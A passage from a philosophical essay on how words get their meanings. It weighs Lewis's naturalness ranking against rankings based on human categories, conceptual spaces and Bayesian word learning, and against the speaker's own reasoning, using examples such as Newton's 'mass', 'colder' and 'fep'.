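where c is the speed of light. In Newton's mechanics, a body's mass doesn't depend on how fast it is moving, and its momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity. According to relativity, the first claim is true of rest mass and false of relativistic mass. The second is true of relativistic mass and false of rest mass, because momentum is actually mv/√(1 − v²/c²). Each candidate therefore makes one of Newton's principles true and the other false.

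Measurement wouldn't have helped him choose. The Earth orbits the Sun at about 30 kilometres per second, or a ten-thousandth of the speed of light. At that speed, M is larger than m by about five parts in a billion. The difference reaches 25% only at six-tenths of the speed of light.

According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hartry Field held that Newton's word "mass" partially referred to both rest mass and relativistic mass. Lewis's ranking instead predicts that Newton was talking about rest mass, as Williams holds, and had a slightly wrong theory of momentum. Rest mass ranks higher because it is the same in every frame of reference, whereas relativistic mass varies between frames. Relativistic mass also has a longer definition, since in suitable units it is rest mass plus kinetic energy. Williams gives simultaneity as a similar case. Before Einstein, people believed that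 whether two events happen at the same time doesn't depend on the observer's motion. We say they were wrong about simultaneity, rather than right about some less interesting relation.

The evidence for this prediction is weaker than it looks, because it consists of what we are inclined to say about Newton. Physicists today generally use "mass" for rest mass, so we naturally use the word in that sense when we report his views. But many twentieth-century textbooks used "mass" for relativistic mass, and their readers might well have said that Newton was right about momentum and wrong to think that mass stays constant. If so, our reading of Newton depends on our own vocabulary, and his word may have been as indeterminate as Field thought. Lewis himself cited Field's example as a case of moderate indeterminacy, in which a word refers equally to two candidates because neither is much better than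 the other.

Other theories can also predict that "mass" means rest mass. Williams notes that this would follow from a causal theory if rest mass affects people and its sum with kinetic energy does not. Sider says that physicists introduce a word like "mass" intending to name a fundamental quantity. In that case, Newton's own intention might favour rest mass, and naturalness would matter only because he cared about it. Still, Lewis's ranking does better here than a human one. People don't notice either quantity the way they notice a chair, and a ranking based on English predicts only that "mass" means mass, which doesn't decide between the two quantities.

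### Amulets and the edge of Europe

Sider thinks naturalness has less influence on everyday words. Suppose a community uses "amulet" as we do, for small ornaments that people think protect them from evil, and all but one of the things they call amulets happen to be gold, and the other is silver. *Gold* is a far more natural property than *amulet*, and nearly everything they say about amulets would be true if the word meant gold. If naturalness could outweigh a small loss of fit, "amulet" would mean gold in this community, and its members would be wrong to call the silver one an amulet, which Sider finds absurd.

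A defender of Lewis could count what people would say in other circumstances as part of fit. These people would call a suitable ornament an amulet whatever it was made of, so *gold* fits badly after all. Sider accepts this reply but expects similar cases to arise however one measures fit. In one, which he takes from John Hawthorne, a physically special line happens to run through the Ural Mountains. Nobody thinks this would make the line the exact boundary of Europe, even though usage leaves the boundary vague and the line would make it precise.

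Sider concludes that for everyday words naturalness rules out the scrambled candidates but doesn't always settle which of the ordinary ones is meant. This is a large concession, because "colder" is an everyday word with at least two ordinary candidates, *lower in temperature* and *colder to the touch*. Temperature is the more natural of the two, but that might not decide what people mean when they call the railing colder than the bench.

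### Where does "shoe" come in the ranking?

Placing *shoe* in Lewis's ranking would require defining it in terms of physics. Shoes can be made of leather, wood or plastic, but they are all, roughly, things people make to wear on their feet. A definition in terms of mass and charge would have to cover feet, wearing, and making something for a purpose. Nobody knows what that definition would be, so nobody knows where *shoe* ranks.

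Lewis considered drawing the line between properties with finite definitions and those without, but rejected it because too many highly unnatural properties also have finite definitions. Showing that *shoe* has a finite definition is therefore not enough. Lewis needed degrees of naturalness, so he had to compare the lengths of definitions.

Perhaps an interpreter can compare the lengths of definitions without knowing them. Williams suggests that when two theories use basic terms about equally distant from physics, the long definitions "cancel out" and the comparison depends on what is left. For example, if the shortest definition of *shoe* has length D, a definition of *shoe before the year 3000 or egg after it* must presumably include something of length D and a good deal more. *Shoe* then has the shorter definition whatever D is, as long as D is finite. The method therefore doesn't cover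 the properties that Sider suspects have only infinite definitions. It is also little help in choosing between *shoe* and *footwear*, because both definitions are unknown and neither obviously contains the other.

Lewis's method may give wrong answers as well as fail to give any. In his 2007 paper, Williams argues that if the world is complex enough and a language simple enough, the method can give the words a definite reference to the wrong things. The sensible meanings need such long definitions in physical terms that a strange set of meanings may have shorter ones.

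### Adding large-scale properties

One repair is to drop the assumption that only physics supplies perfectly natural properties. According to reasoning that Williams associates with Jonathan Schaffer, perfectly natural properties are supposed to account for laws, real similarities and causes, and geologists, biologists and ecologists find all of these in the large-scale world. If some biological properties are perfectly natural, *foot* could have quite a short definition, and the definition of *shoe* might become manageable.

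But shoes are artefacts, and it is unclear how to define them even with the whole vocabulary of biology. The same goes for many everyday verbs and for words like "cruel", which both describe and evaluate. One could add psychology to the list, but then beliefs and desires might be perfectly natural, and a science of meaning might even add reference. Each added property makes the definitions easier but leaves the theory explaining less about how meaning arises in a physical world.

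The repair also changes what it is to be perfectly natural. Many of Lewis's followers think that perfectly natural properties can vary independently of one another. If being a tiger were one of them, an animal could be physically identical to a tiger without being a tiger. Biological kinds also have vague boundaries, so a world whose basic properties included them would seem to be vague at the most basic level. Williams objects that the repair revises our picture of the whole world to accommodate language, which is only a small part of it.

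### Taking comparisons as basic

The other repair keeps the ranking but gives up definitions. Green is more natural than grue, and being human is more natural than being the scrambled counterpart of a human. Philosophers were confident of these comparisons before anyone tried to derive them from physics, so one could treat them as basic facts. It would then not matter that nobody can define a shoe, or that there may be no lowest level of perfectly natural properties.

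Some of Lewis's other theories would suffer. He defined exact duplicates as things that share their perfectly natural properties, and his later attempt with Rae Langton to do without a perfectly natural level proved much more troublesome. For interpretation, the main difficulty is the cycle in Williams's example of "rock", "tree" and "human". The table shows how natural each word's meaning is under three interpretations, A, B and C, that fit equally well.

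| | "rock" | "tree" | "human" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most natural | A | B | C |
| Second | B | C | A |
| Least natural | C | A | B |

Interpretation A assigns meanings to "rock" and "human" that are more natural than B's. B's meanings for "rock" and "tree" are more natural than C's, and C's meanings for "tree" and "human" are more natural than A's. This cycle is Condorcet's voting paradox, with words in place of voters.

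Definition lengths would break the cycle. Suppose the lengths for A, B and C are 10, 11 and 12 for "rock", 40, 20 and 25 for "tree", and 31, 32 and 30 for "human". The order in each column matches the table, and the totals are 81, 63 and 67, so B is best. If the lengths were instead 10, 30 and 40 for "rock" and 22, 20 and 21 for "tree", the order in each column would be the same, but the totals would be 63, 82 and 91, and A would be best. Determining the winner therefore requires knowing how much more natural one candidate is than another, not just their order.

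Other ways of combining the three orders are unlikely to avoid the problem. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow's Theorem* explains, Kenneth Arrow proved that, except in very simple cases, no method of combining rankings meets all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. One condition is that the result for A and B should depend only on how each voter ranks those two. The theorem may not apply to meanings, because Arrow assumed that the voters' rankings could come in any combination. Morreau (2013), in *Mr. Fit, Mr. Simplicity and Mr. Scope*, rejects that assumption for a simplified model of how scientists choose theories, but finds that related theorems with weaker assumptions still apply there. According to Williams, Hansen and Morreau have argued that a version of Arrow's theorem does raise a problem for rankings of interpretations.

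A defender of this repair could treat amounts of naturalness as basic too. Dorr and Hawthorne note that Lewis wanted to ask whether one property is much more natural than another or only slightly so, which means amounts were already part of his theory. But he got them by counting the symbols in a definition. Without definitions, the defender would have to accept, as unexplained facts, that *tree* is more natural than its rival by a certain margin and that this margin is large enough to make up for a loss on "rock". Someone who ranks meanings by salience also has to combine results across words, but can at least start from quantities that psychologists know how to measure, such as how quickly people recognise a chair.

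## The view that human categories set the ranking

Nobody knows how long the definition of "shoe" would be in Lewis's ideal language of physics. Williams considers, without endorsing, an alternative called *parochial eligibility*, which keeps the rest of Lewis's theory but measures the length of definitions in a language that people speak. This makes precise the idea that people's own categories decide what their words mean.

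### Measuring definitions in English

A property's score is the length of its shortest definition in a chosen language L, and the rest works as in Lewis's theory. Different choices of L can connect the same words to different things, so the question is which L, if any, connects them to what they actually refer to.

English is an obvious language to try, since linguists already use it, with some technical additions, to write down the meanings of words. If one counts connectives, the meanings of "shoe", "string" and "green" score 0 because each is a single word. *Grue* is "green and observed before t, or blue and not observed before t", which scores 4 because it contains two "and"s, an "or" and a "not". Philosophers have since added "grue" to English, which arguably lowers its score to 0 too. Williams doubts that this matters much, because English has no grue-like counterparts for the rest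 of its vocabulary, so reading "green" as grue would fit badly with everything else people say.

This theory is better than a list of what each English word refers to ("duck" refers to ducks, "rabbit" to rabbits). If English speakers had used "duck" for rabbits and "rabbit" for ducks, the list would be wrong, but parochial eligibility would still give the right answers, because both properties would still score 0 and usage would determine which one each word referred to. The theory also applies to French, which the list doesn't cover.

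### Objections to English

The theory still contains a list, though. A property gets the best score if it is being a shoe, or being string, or being sealing wax, and so on through the dictionary. These properties have nothing in common except that English has words for them. French, Mandarin, or the English of another period would give a different list. In Williams's example, "spork" would be on a list based on the English of 2000 but not on one based on the English of 1900.

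How bad this is depends on whether reference explains anything. Hartry Field once compared reference to chemical valence, the capacity of an element's atoms to form bonds. He thought it would be laughable to explain valence by listing each element with its valence. He later decided that such a list is a bad account only if it can't explain what chemists use valence to explain. If Sider is right that the reference of people's words helps to explain what they write, a list drawn from the English dictionary is a poor account of reference. Williams thinks an arbitrary list may be acceptable if only the truth conditions of whole sentences explain anything.

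The list is also circular, since it includes words such as "refers", and it can't say which kind of mass Newton meant.

The theory could also impose English speakers' category boundaries on speakers of other languages. If French speakers used "vert" for slightly bluer shades, the theory could still assign *green* to it, because *green* scores 0, while describing the bluer colour in English takes a long phrase, if it is possible at all.

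Even the English word "that" is a problem, because speakers can use it to pick out any property, including a scrambled one. A scrambled interpretation written entirely with "that" would therefore score as well as a sensible one.

The Ectoplasmians' world contains things that English has no words for, so most of what they talk about has no score. Williams suggests saying that their words stand in a relation to things that is similar to reference but isn't reference, and that is defined by starting from a different language. This saves the theory by reserving reference for creatures like us, which seems a serious drawback.

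He also suggests revising English before using it. One would remove words such as "refers", add a word for every property similar to one that already has a word, and drop words that rest on confusions. The additions would deal with "vert", since the bluer colour would have its own word and also score 0. Dropping confused words would make the view again predict that Newton's "mass" meant rest mass, if physicists have learned that rest mass is the more useful quantity, because the best version of English would then use "mass" for it. In his 2010 draft, Williams thought that this could lead to a credible theory, which philosophers could use if naturalness failed them.

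However, human categories no longer do much to set the ranking in the revised theory. It gives the right answer about mass because it relies on what physicists have discovered. And adding a word for every property similar to *green* requires knowing which properties those are.

### A space of similarities

Psychologists ask people how similar pairs of things are, then use a computer to place the things as points in a space, with more similar things closer together. For colour, the space has three dimensions: brightness, which runs from black to white; hue, which goes round in a circle; and saturation. Douven and Gärdenfors report in *What Are Natural Concepts?* that people's judgements of similarity agree closely, though not perfectly, in many domains. Vision scientists have explained the shape of the colour space by how the retina works. A space like this could replace English in the theory,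 because people who speak different languages may still share it.

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors proposed a test for which regions of such a space are natural properties. Gärdenfors (1992), in *Three Levels of Inductive Inference*, requires them to be *convex*, which means that anything between two members is also a member. In symbols, a region R is convex if, whenever x and y are in R,

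λx + (1 − λ)y is in R for every λ from 0 to 1.

On a scale of length, *between 10 and 20 centimetres* is convex, but *under 10 or over 20 centimetres* is not. Grue is not convex in a space that has time as well as colour. A green thing before t and a blue thing after t are both grue, but a point partway between them has a colour that is neither green nor blue, so it is not grue at any time. Gärdenfors conjectured that most basic words in natural languages stand for convex regions of some space, even where nobody knows its dimensions.

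Convex regions are easy to learn, because someone who has seen a few members can fill in everything between them. They also suit communication. Douven and Gärdenfors describe a game, devised by Gerhard Jäger and Robert van Rooij, in which a sender sees a point in a space and uses one of a fixed set of signals to tell a receiver where it is. The closer the receiver's guess is to the point, the better both players do. If the receiver has a best guess, or prototype, for each signal, the sender should choose the signal whose prototype is nearest to the point. The points nearer to one prototype than to another lie on one side of a straight boundary, so the points nearest to a given prototype form a convex region. Jäger and van Rooij proved that the game has an equilibrium of this kind, in which neither player can do better by changing strategy alone.

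But convexity does not narrow the candidates down enough. Any flat cut through the colour space divides it into two convex regions, and most such cuts give categories that nobody would think of naming. The game doesn't narrow them down much further, because Jäger and van Rooij's space was a disc, and rotating any solution gives another that works just as well.

### Well-designed categories

Douven and Gärdenfors therefore add that natural concepts belong to a well-designed system. The system should have few enough categories to remember and enough to be useful. Each category should have a prototype that represents its members well and is easy to tell from other prototypes, and people should be able to learn the categories from a few examples. These aims can conflict. A carpenter needs separate categories for ball-peen hammers and tack hammers, which most people can do without.

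Part of this has a formula, which Douven and Gärdenfors take from work by Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal. Let sim(x, y) be the similarity of x and y on a scale from 0 to 1. The *well-formedness* of a way of dividing things into categories is

W = Σ sim(x, y) + Σ [1 − sim(x, y)],

where the first sum covers pairs in the same category and the second covers pairs in different categories. Suppose a robin and a sparrow have a similarity of 0.9, the robin and a trout 0.2, and the sparrow and the trout 0.3. Putting the two birds together and the trout by itself scores 0.9 + 0.8 + 0.7 = 2.4. One category for all three scores only 1.4, and three separate categories score 1.6.

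Most of the evidence that languages follow such principles comes from colour naming, which psychologists have studied far more thoroughly than any other domain. There is a parallel in speech sounds. The phoneticians Liljencrants and Lindblom treated vowels as particles that repel one another in a container, and calculated where a given number of them would settle. For three to six vowels, the predictions closely matched the vowels of real languages. The predictions were less accurate for larger systems, perhaps because speakers also prefer vowels that are easy to pronounce.

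Douven and Gärdenfors accept that, under the formula, a space may have several best divisions, and that others may be nearly as good. The formula also assumes that everything belongs to exactly one category, but words can stand for nested categories, as when the same creature is a sparrow, a bird and an animal. W can compare whole sets of categories, but an interpreter can't use it to decide which of these three a new word stands for.

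### Which objections survive

Replacing English with a similarity space solves the problem of "vert". A region slightly bluer than *green* is just as convex, so the English boundary has no advantage and French usage determines what "vert" means. The space contains no words, so the problems with "refers" and "that" don't arise. There is also less need to choose arbitrarily between English and Mandarin if speakers of both judge similarity in nearly the same way.

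The theory need not choose the human space, which may seem just as arbitrary, because it can use the space of whoever is speaking. The Ectoplasmians would then have their own, provided they judge some things to be more alike than others. This improves on Williams's version by replacing the list with a general rule. It also means that an interpreter who is not an Ectoplasmian cannot rely on its own sense of similarity when interpreting them.

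The circularity returns when we choose a conceptual space. Scholz and Vosgerau (2025), in *Conceptual spaces*, quote Gärdenfors's worry that people could choose a space to make their favourite properties come out natural. Similarity ratings limit the choice but don't settle it. Ratings of chairs are also ratings of cheggs (chairs before the year 3000 or eggs after it), so they fit equally well with a space in which *chegg* is convex and *chair* is not. Facts about the retina may help exclude scrambled colours, but only if we describe the retina in unscrambled terms. A defender of human categories therefore seems to need some naturalness to start with, even if human similarity determines the rest.

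Newton's word "mass" is also still a problem for this view. Gärdenfors points out that the distinction between mass and weight corresponds to nothing in human psychology, and he thinks scientists add new dimensions to the conceptual space when they discover such distinctions. A space without those dimensions gives no reason to prefer rest mass to relativistic mass as the meaning of Newton's word, and adding them makes the ranking depend on physics again.

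His other example, the distinction between temperature and heat, is relevant to the cold railing. In a space made from ratings of how things feel, the railing and the bench are far apart, and *colder to the touch* is just a direction. Temperature is a dimension people have to learn. The theory predicts that "colder" meant *colder to the touch* before there were thermometers, but its prediction is less clear for someone who has studied physics and has both dimensions.

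Scholz and Vosgerau also object that the approach works best for things close to perception, such as colours, tastes and sounds. Gärdenfors himself has called functional properties an enigma for his theory. This is awkward because "shoe" was one of the words that made Lewis's version look hopeless, and something is a shoe largely because people wear it on their feet. Psychologists can collect ratings of how similar shoes are to socks, but it is hard to say what dimensions the resulting space would have.

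Their main criticism is that a well-designed space does not distinguish real kinds from fictional ones. Orcs are as easy to think about as wolves, so *orc* would count as a natural concept. They conclude that the theory describes which concepts human minds can use efficiently, rather than which divisions exist in the world. This seems right as a criticism of an account of naturalness, but it is not a problem for an account of meaning. People can mean orcs by "orc", and an interpreter who ranked *orc* far below *wolf* because there are no orcs would misunderstand them.

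### Learning what a "fep" is

A ranking has to combine with the evidence of usage somehow. Lewis spoke of balancing eligibility against fit, but he gave no rule for how much of one makes up for a lack of the other. Bayes' rule provides one. If h is a candidate meaning and X is the set of examples to which a speaker has applied the word, then

p(h | X) = p(X | h) × p(h) / Σ p(X | h′) × p(h′),

where the sum covers all the candidates h′. The *prior*, p(h), is the probability of the candidate before the evidence of usage counts, so it plays the part of the ranking. The *likelihood*, p(X | h), is the probability of these examples if the word means h, and plays the part of fit.

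Xu and Tenenbaum (2007), in *Word Learning as Bayesian Inference*, tested whether people learn words in this way. They told 22 students that a puppet spoke a different language and needed help picking out the objects he wanted. The students saw photographs of one or three objects with a new word, such as "fep", and then picked out the other feps from 24 more photographs. If the first example was a Dalmatian, the 24 were two more Dalmatians, two other dogs, four other animals, and 16 vegetables and vehicles. Other words appeared with peppers or trucks.

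Xu and Tenenbaum also tested children aged three and four, using toys. In one experiment, 36 children chose freely from the 24 objects. They chose far fewer than the adults did, perhaps because some were reluctant to pick more than a few. In the next, the experimenter asked another 36 children about ten objects, one at a time. When children saw only one example, she named it three times, so that they heard the word as often as children who saw three examples. She also used terriers instead of Dalmatians, which had fascinated some children, perhaps because those toys came from a popular film.

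The table shows how often people extended the word to other objects, combining the results for dogs, peppers and trucks. The figures for children come from the later experiment.

| Examples | Adults: other dogs | Adults: other animals | Children: other dogs | Children: other animals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One Dalmatian (terrier for children) | 76% | 9% | 40% | 17% |
| Three Dalmatians (terriers for children) | 16% | 1% | 6% | 0% |
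| Three different dogs | 91% | 4% | 75% | 8% |
| Three different animals | 91% | 87% | 88% | 62% |

The fall from 76% to 16% is interesting because any meaning that fits one Dalmatian also fits three, so the extra examples ruled nothing out. People seem to have reasoned that if "fep" meant *dog*, it would be a strange coincidence for all three feps to be Dalmatians. The children's answers fell in the same way, although they had heard the word three times in both cases, so their answers depended on the number of different objects with the name.

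### The size principle

Xu and Tenenbaum explain this by assuming that the examples are a random sample of the things the word applies to. If h applies to size(h) things, the chance of drawing any one of them is 1/size(h). For n examples, the likelihood is

p(X | h) = (1 / size(h))ⁿ

if h applies to all the examples, and 0 if it doesn't. They call this the *size principle*. Smaller categories have an advantage, and it grows rapidly with each example.

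An invented world has 3 Dalmatians, 12 dogs (including the Dalmatians) and 45 animals (including the dogs). The prior is 0.6 for *dog*, because people prefer basic-level categories, and 0.2 each for *Dalmatian* and *animal*. After one Dalmatian, prior times likelihood is 0.2/3 = 0.0667 for *Dalmatian*, 0.6/12 = 0.05 for *dog* and 0.2/45 = 0.0044 for *animal*. Dividing each result by their total, 0.1211, gives the probabilities in the table. After three Dalmatians, the calculation divides the priors by 3³, 12³ and 45³ instead.

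| Candidate | Size | Prior | After one Dalmatian | After three Dalmatians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Dalmatian* | 3 | 0.2 | 55.0% | 95.5% |
| *Dog* | 12 | 0.6 | 41.3% | 4.5% |
| *Animal* | 45 | 0.2 | 3.7% | 0.03% |

*Dalmatian* has a probability of about 55% after one Dalmatian example and about 95% after three, although *dog* started with three times its probability. The chance that a poodle is a fep is the total probability of the candidates that include poodles, which is 45% after one Dalmatian and 4.5% after three. If the three examples are different kinds of dog, *Dalmatian* is ruled out and *dog* rises to more than 99%.

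Xu and Tenenbaum's model needs both the prior and the size principle. When they removed the size principle and kept the prior, the model no longer narrowed the meaning enough after three similar examples. A rule of always choosing the smallest category that fits, without a prior, made the meaning far too narrow after a single example.

The principle assumes random sampling. A linguist who has heard an untranslated word three times, each time near a robin, might conclude that it means *robin* rather than *bird*. But if robins are the only birds in the area at that time of year, the linguist would hear the word near robins even if it meant *bird*, so the three examples are no better evidence than one.

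### A prior made from similarity judgements

The students also rated how similar pairs of the objects were, on a scale from 1 to 9. Xu and Tenenbaum used the ratings to build a tree, with a computer repeatedly joining the most similar objects or groups. Each group in the tree, with two trivial exceptions, became a candidate meaning. Most of the prior's effect comes from this step, which reduces about 35 trillion possible sets of the 45 objects to a few dozen. If all the sets had the same prior, the size principle would always favour the set containing only the examples, and nobody could apply a word to anything new.

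The prior also varies within the tree. The height of a group is the average dissimilarity of its members, and the model gives each group a prior in proportion to

height(next larger group) − height(group).

A group's score is large when its members resemble one another much more than they resemble anything else. The group of all dogs scored 0.131, while a smaller group, roughly the dogs with a lot of white on them, scored 0.023. Height also stood in for group size in the likelihood, because no count of the world's dogs was available.

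With this prior, the correlation between the model's predictions and the adults' choices was 0.89. But the model extended words to other dogs less often than the adults did. When Xu and Tenenbaum multiplied the priors of *dog*, *truck* and *pepper* by ten, the correlation rose to 0.99. For the children, the correlation was 0.91 without the extra weight and 0.89 with it. Xu and Tenenbaum suggest that adults have learned from experience that people usually name things at the basic level.

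This matters for parochial eligibility because the extra weight went to categories with basic-level names in English. The similarity tree alone did not single out all of these categories. It barely separated the trucks from a group that also included a long yellow school bus. So similarity explains much of how adults guess a word's meaning, but the best prediction also used some English vocabulary, the arbitrary element that the similarity space should have removed. One could reply that knowing how people usually name things is part of the evidence of usage and need not be in the ranking. But Mr. Frog's listeners had no such evidence about his language, and apparently assumed that it worked like theirs.

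Another reason for caution is that the similarity ratings are not fully independent of the behaviour they predict. The students gave them after learning the words, and Xu and Tenenbaum asked them to attend to the same features that had guided their choices.

### Candidates that agree on every use

The experiments show how people guess what a word means, not what makes it mean that. The two are plausibly connected. Children learn words from a few examples, and if they all have similar priors, they will tend to arrive at the same salient meaning. A community could hardly keep using a word for one thing if each new generation took it to mean something else. On this account, human categories influence meaning by influencing which conventions survive.

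Their influence is greatest where usage gives no help. For any two candidates that fit all the examples, Bayes' rule gives

p(h₁ | X) / p(h₂ | X) = [p(h₁) / p(h₂)] × [size(h₂) / size(h₁)]ⁿ.

In the invented world, the second factor for *Dalmatian* against *dog* is 4ⁿ, which soon outweighs almost any prior. But if two candidates apply to equally many things, the factor is 1 however many examples there are. Suppose this is true of *green* and *grue*. Then a million green emeralds, all observed before t, leave the odds between them unchanged, so someone who thinks "green" means *green* must have started with a prior that favours it.

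"Colder" is a milder case. A learner who has heard it only in comparisons like ice and tea can't tell whether it means *lower in temperature* or *colder to the touch*. More comparisons of that kind won't help much, because the two readings are about the same size. A prior based on how things feel would favour *colder to the touch*. If someone then calls a railing colder than a bench at the same temperature, the formula gives *lower in temperature* a likelihood of 0, because it doesn't allow for speakers' mistakes. A learner who knew that touch can mislead people would keep both candidates, and might ask the speaker to look at a thermometer.

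## The view that the speaker's own reasoning sets the ranking

Suppose the person who called the railing colder than the bench learns from a thermometer that both are at minus two degrees. They might say "Then I was wrong", or they might say "It's still colder to sit on, and that's what I meant." Some philosophers think that replies like these show what the word stood for all along. In their view, naturalness helps determine what a word stands for only if it plays a part in the speaker's thinking, for example because the speaker intends the word to name a natural kind of thing.

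### Gold, weight and Canberra

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *Twentieth Excursus*, distinguishes two ways in which naturalness could affect what a word refers to. The word could refer to the more natural candidate whether or not speakers have any views about naturalness, or naturalness could be part of what speakers believe about the thing they are naming. For example, someone who uses the word "electron" may think of electrons as the fairly natural things that play a certain role in physics, and the word then refers to whatever fits that description.

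Chalmers borrows his argument for the second way from Lewis. Lewis accepted that what a name refers to often depends on what caused people to use it, but he thought causes matter because speakers take them to matter. When people consider imaginary cases, they judge that "Gödel" refers to the man responsible for our use of the name, so this condition is part of their own theory of who Gödel is.

Chalmers thinks there is evidence of the same kind about naturalness. Naturalness matters more for some words than for others. "Mass" has to name something natural. "Weight" is less demanding, since otherwise it would presumably refer to mass, and "Canberra" is less demanding still. These differences match speakers' attitudes, which would be a strange coincidence if naturalness affected reference independently of those attitudes. Speakers also apply the standard themselves. "Gold" refers to the element,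 not to a category that also includes fool's gold, and ordinary users of the word made that judgement once they knew the facts.

Schwarz makes a similar point about whales. According to a familiar story, people called whales "fish" until scientists discovered that whales aren't fish. Schwarz doesn't believe the story, but he thinks it could be true only if speakers already required a fish to resemble other fish in constitution and ancestry as well as appearance. Speakers have no such requirement for "bachelor", so nobody could find out that a man isn't a bachelor by discovering that he lacks some hidden feature typical bachelors share.

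### The informed-judgement test

Chalmers then asks how far naturalness could outweigh speakers' own views. He distinguishes *thin* fit, which leaves out speakers' views about naturalness, from *thick* fit, which includes them. A category containing both gold and fool's gold might fit people's use of "gold" well in the thin sense, but it fits badly in the thick sense if they think of gold as a single substance. So naturalness can outweigh thin fit. Whether it can also outweigh thick fit depends on whether a word could refer to something other than what its users would say it refers to if they knew the relevant facts and thought carefully. Those facts can't include what their words mean, since that is the question being asked.

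If naturalness can outweigh thick fit, well-informed and careful speakers could be badly wrong about what their own words mean. Chalmers gives an extreme case, which he tentatively credits to John Hawthorne. People use "Europe" for a region with a very complicated outline. A rectangle is simpler, so perhaps Europe is really rectangular and most of our beliefs about its borders are false. Similarly, someone who introduced "glub" for octagonal tables might have named something else.

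A defender could say that anyone who learned the correct theory of meaning would see that Europe is rectangular. Chalmers finds this almost as unattractive, because everyone except a few philosophers would still be wrong about the shape of Europe. In addition, the evidence for reference magnets comes from ordinary people's judgements about words like "gold", so using that evidence to overrule judgements of the same kind would be odd.

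If naturalness can't outweigh thick fit, it changes what a word refers to only where speakers already take it into account, so it seems unnecessary as an outside influence. Chalmers says that perhaps the best reply is that it still breaks ties, since far too many interpretations fit speakers' theories. But it would have to do this for only one word, "natural". Once that word refers to naturalness, speakers can use it in descriptions such as "the natural stuff that looks like this", and those descriptions can settle what other words refer to. "Natural" would refer to naturalness because naturalness is itself so natural, which Chalmers finds aesthetically pleasing but odd.

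This half of the dilemma is weaker, because a theory can be odd and still be true. Chalmers agrees that something other than speakers' descriptions has to connect language with the world. He suggests that conscious experience does this for a few basic concepts, such as colour and space, and that patterns of inference do it for logic and mathematics. He admits that turning this sketch into a theory would take an enormous amount of work.

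He also allows naturalness a limited role independent of the speaker's own reasoning, for speakers whose judgements are missing or irrational. Suppose someone adds small numbers correctly but insists that 65 + 78 = 5. Their answers match correct quaddition, yet we would say that they mean addition and have made a mistake. One explanation is that they aren't reasoning as they should, and another is that addition is more natural than quaddition. If naturalness is the explanation, it overrules errors and fills gaps, but it never overrules the considered judgement of a rational speaker. But 5 is an error only if "+" already means addition, so an interpreter can't remove the errors before working out what the speaker meant.

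### Asking the person who touched the railing

Chalmers's test is easy to apply to "colder", though he doesn't discuss the word. We tell the speaker that the railing and the bench are at the same temperature, and explain why the railing feels colder. A speaker who then withdraws the claim meant *lower in temperature*, while one who stands by it and explains that it was about touch meant *colder to the touch*. Two people in the same conversation could therefore mean different things by "colder".

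The answers need careful reading. A person who says "So it isn't colder after all" may be admitting a mistake, or may have just decided to use the word as physicists do. It would help to ask whether their earlier statement was false. "I meant that it feels colder" and "It only feels colder" also sound alike, but "only" suggests that the original claim was about something other than how it feels. The speaker's purpose is also relevant, since someone telling a friend where to sit may not care about the thermometer reading.

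Many people will never have thought about the difference between temperature and the feeling of cold, and may have no settled view about which they mean. If naturalness settles the meaning in such cases, as Chalmers allows, these people mean temperature. But his argument doesn't show that naturalness must settle it. Someone who prefers human categories could say that in these cases the word means whatever is most salient to the speaker, which here is probably the feeling of cold.

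### What Lewis used naturalness for

Lewis himself may not have thought that naturalness directly affects what words mean. According to Weatherson's *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning*, Lewis held that people speak a language by having a convention of being truthful in it and trusting others to be. Having a convention is a matter of having certain beliefs and desires, so Lewis also needed an account of what people believe and want. Part of that account was the principle of charity, which favours interpretations that make people reasonable. On Weatherson's reading, naturalness matters only here, because it affects what it is reasonable to believe.

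Suppose someone who has seen many green emeralds says, "All emeralds are green." If "green" meant *grue*, they could be speaking truthfully only if they believed, without evidence, that emeralds nobody observes before t are blue. A listener who trusted them would have to form the same unfounded belief. If "green" means *green*, both speaker and listener are reasonable, so the interpreter doesn't need a separate rule that words have natural meanings.

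Weatherson uses the same method against Williams's argument that, under a ranking by definition length, ordinary sentences might turn out to be about strange things, such as parts of a mathematical structure. When O'Leary says, "The beer is in the fridge," Daniels walks to the fridge. This makes sense if the sentence is about beer but not if it is about mathematics. Weatherson himself once left Lower Manhattan with his family after hearing the mayor say that people were evacuating it ahead of a hurricane. Leaving would also have been a strange response if the mayor's sentence had been about mathematics.

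Listeners' behavior could also help interpret "colder". If people sit on the bench after hearing that the railing is colder, their choice fits both readings. But if they move delicate plants away from the railing to protect them from frost, they have probably taken the speaker to mean temperature.

Schwarz thinks Lewis could have relied even less on naturalness. When Mary orders mushroom soup, an interpreter could suppose that she wants a saucer of mud and believes that ordering soup will get her one. Mud is hardly less natural than soup, so the interpreter has to rule this out by assuming that people don't want saucers of mud. Schwarz suspects that similar assumptions about ordinary human wants and beliefs rule out most other strange interpretations. He adds that people's own sense of what is natural might provide a ranking where one is still needed, and that Lewis was too quick to dismiss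 this idea as circular.

### Naturalness as a guide to belief

If naturalness matters because it affects what is reasonable to believe, the relevant kind may not be the kind that physicists discover. Weatherson separates *metaphysical* naturalness, which has to do with real similarity and laws of nature, from *epistemic* naturalness, which has to do with how little evidence people need before they can reasonably generalise. People easily generalise about colours, although colours are not very natural metaphysically. Being an electron is very natural metaphysically, but Weatherson doesn't see how someone who didn't know that could reasonably infer one electron's mass from another's.

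He thinks only epistemic naturalness explains the emerald case. Lewis treated beliefs as being about properties, so believing that all emeralds are green is believing that one has the property of *being in a world where all emeralds are green*. Everything in such a world has that property, including teacups, so sharing it doesn't make things similar. The same is true of *being in a world where all emeralds are grue*. The two properties differ little in metaphysical naturalness, but believing that one has the second takes much more evidence.

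Weatherson leaves open what makes a property epistemically natural, but mentions the possibility that it depends on how human beings in fact generalise. The ranking would then depend on human minds after all, though on how people learn from experience rather than on what they notice or name.

He still thinks that "use plus naturalness" is a good rule of thumb for working out what particular words mean. Drobňák (2017), in *Epistemological Naturalness*, objects that the rule is safe only if the two kinds of naturalness always agree, and that nobody has said how to measure the epistemic kind. Someone who goes by taste would count everything that tastes of vanilla as vanilla essence, but a chemist would find two compounds, vanillin and ethylvanillin, and might classify them separately. Which evidence should count depends on what people need, and the chemistry doesn't matter for baking a cheesecake.

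### The dispute over Lewis's letters

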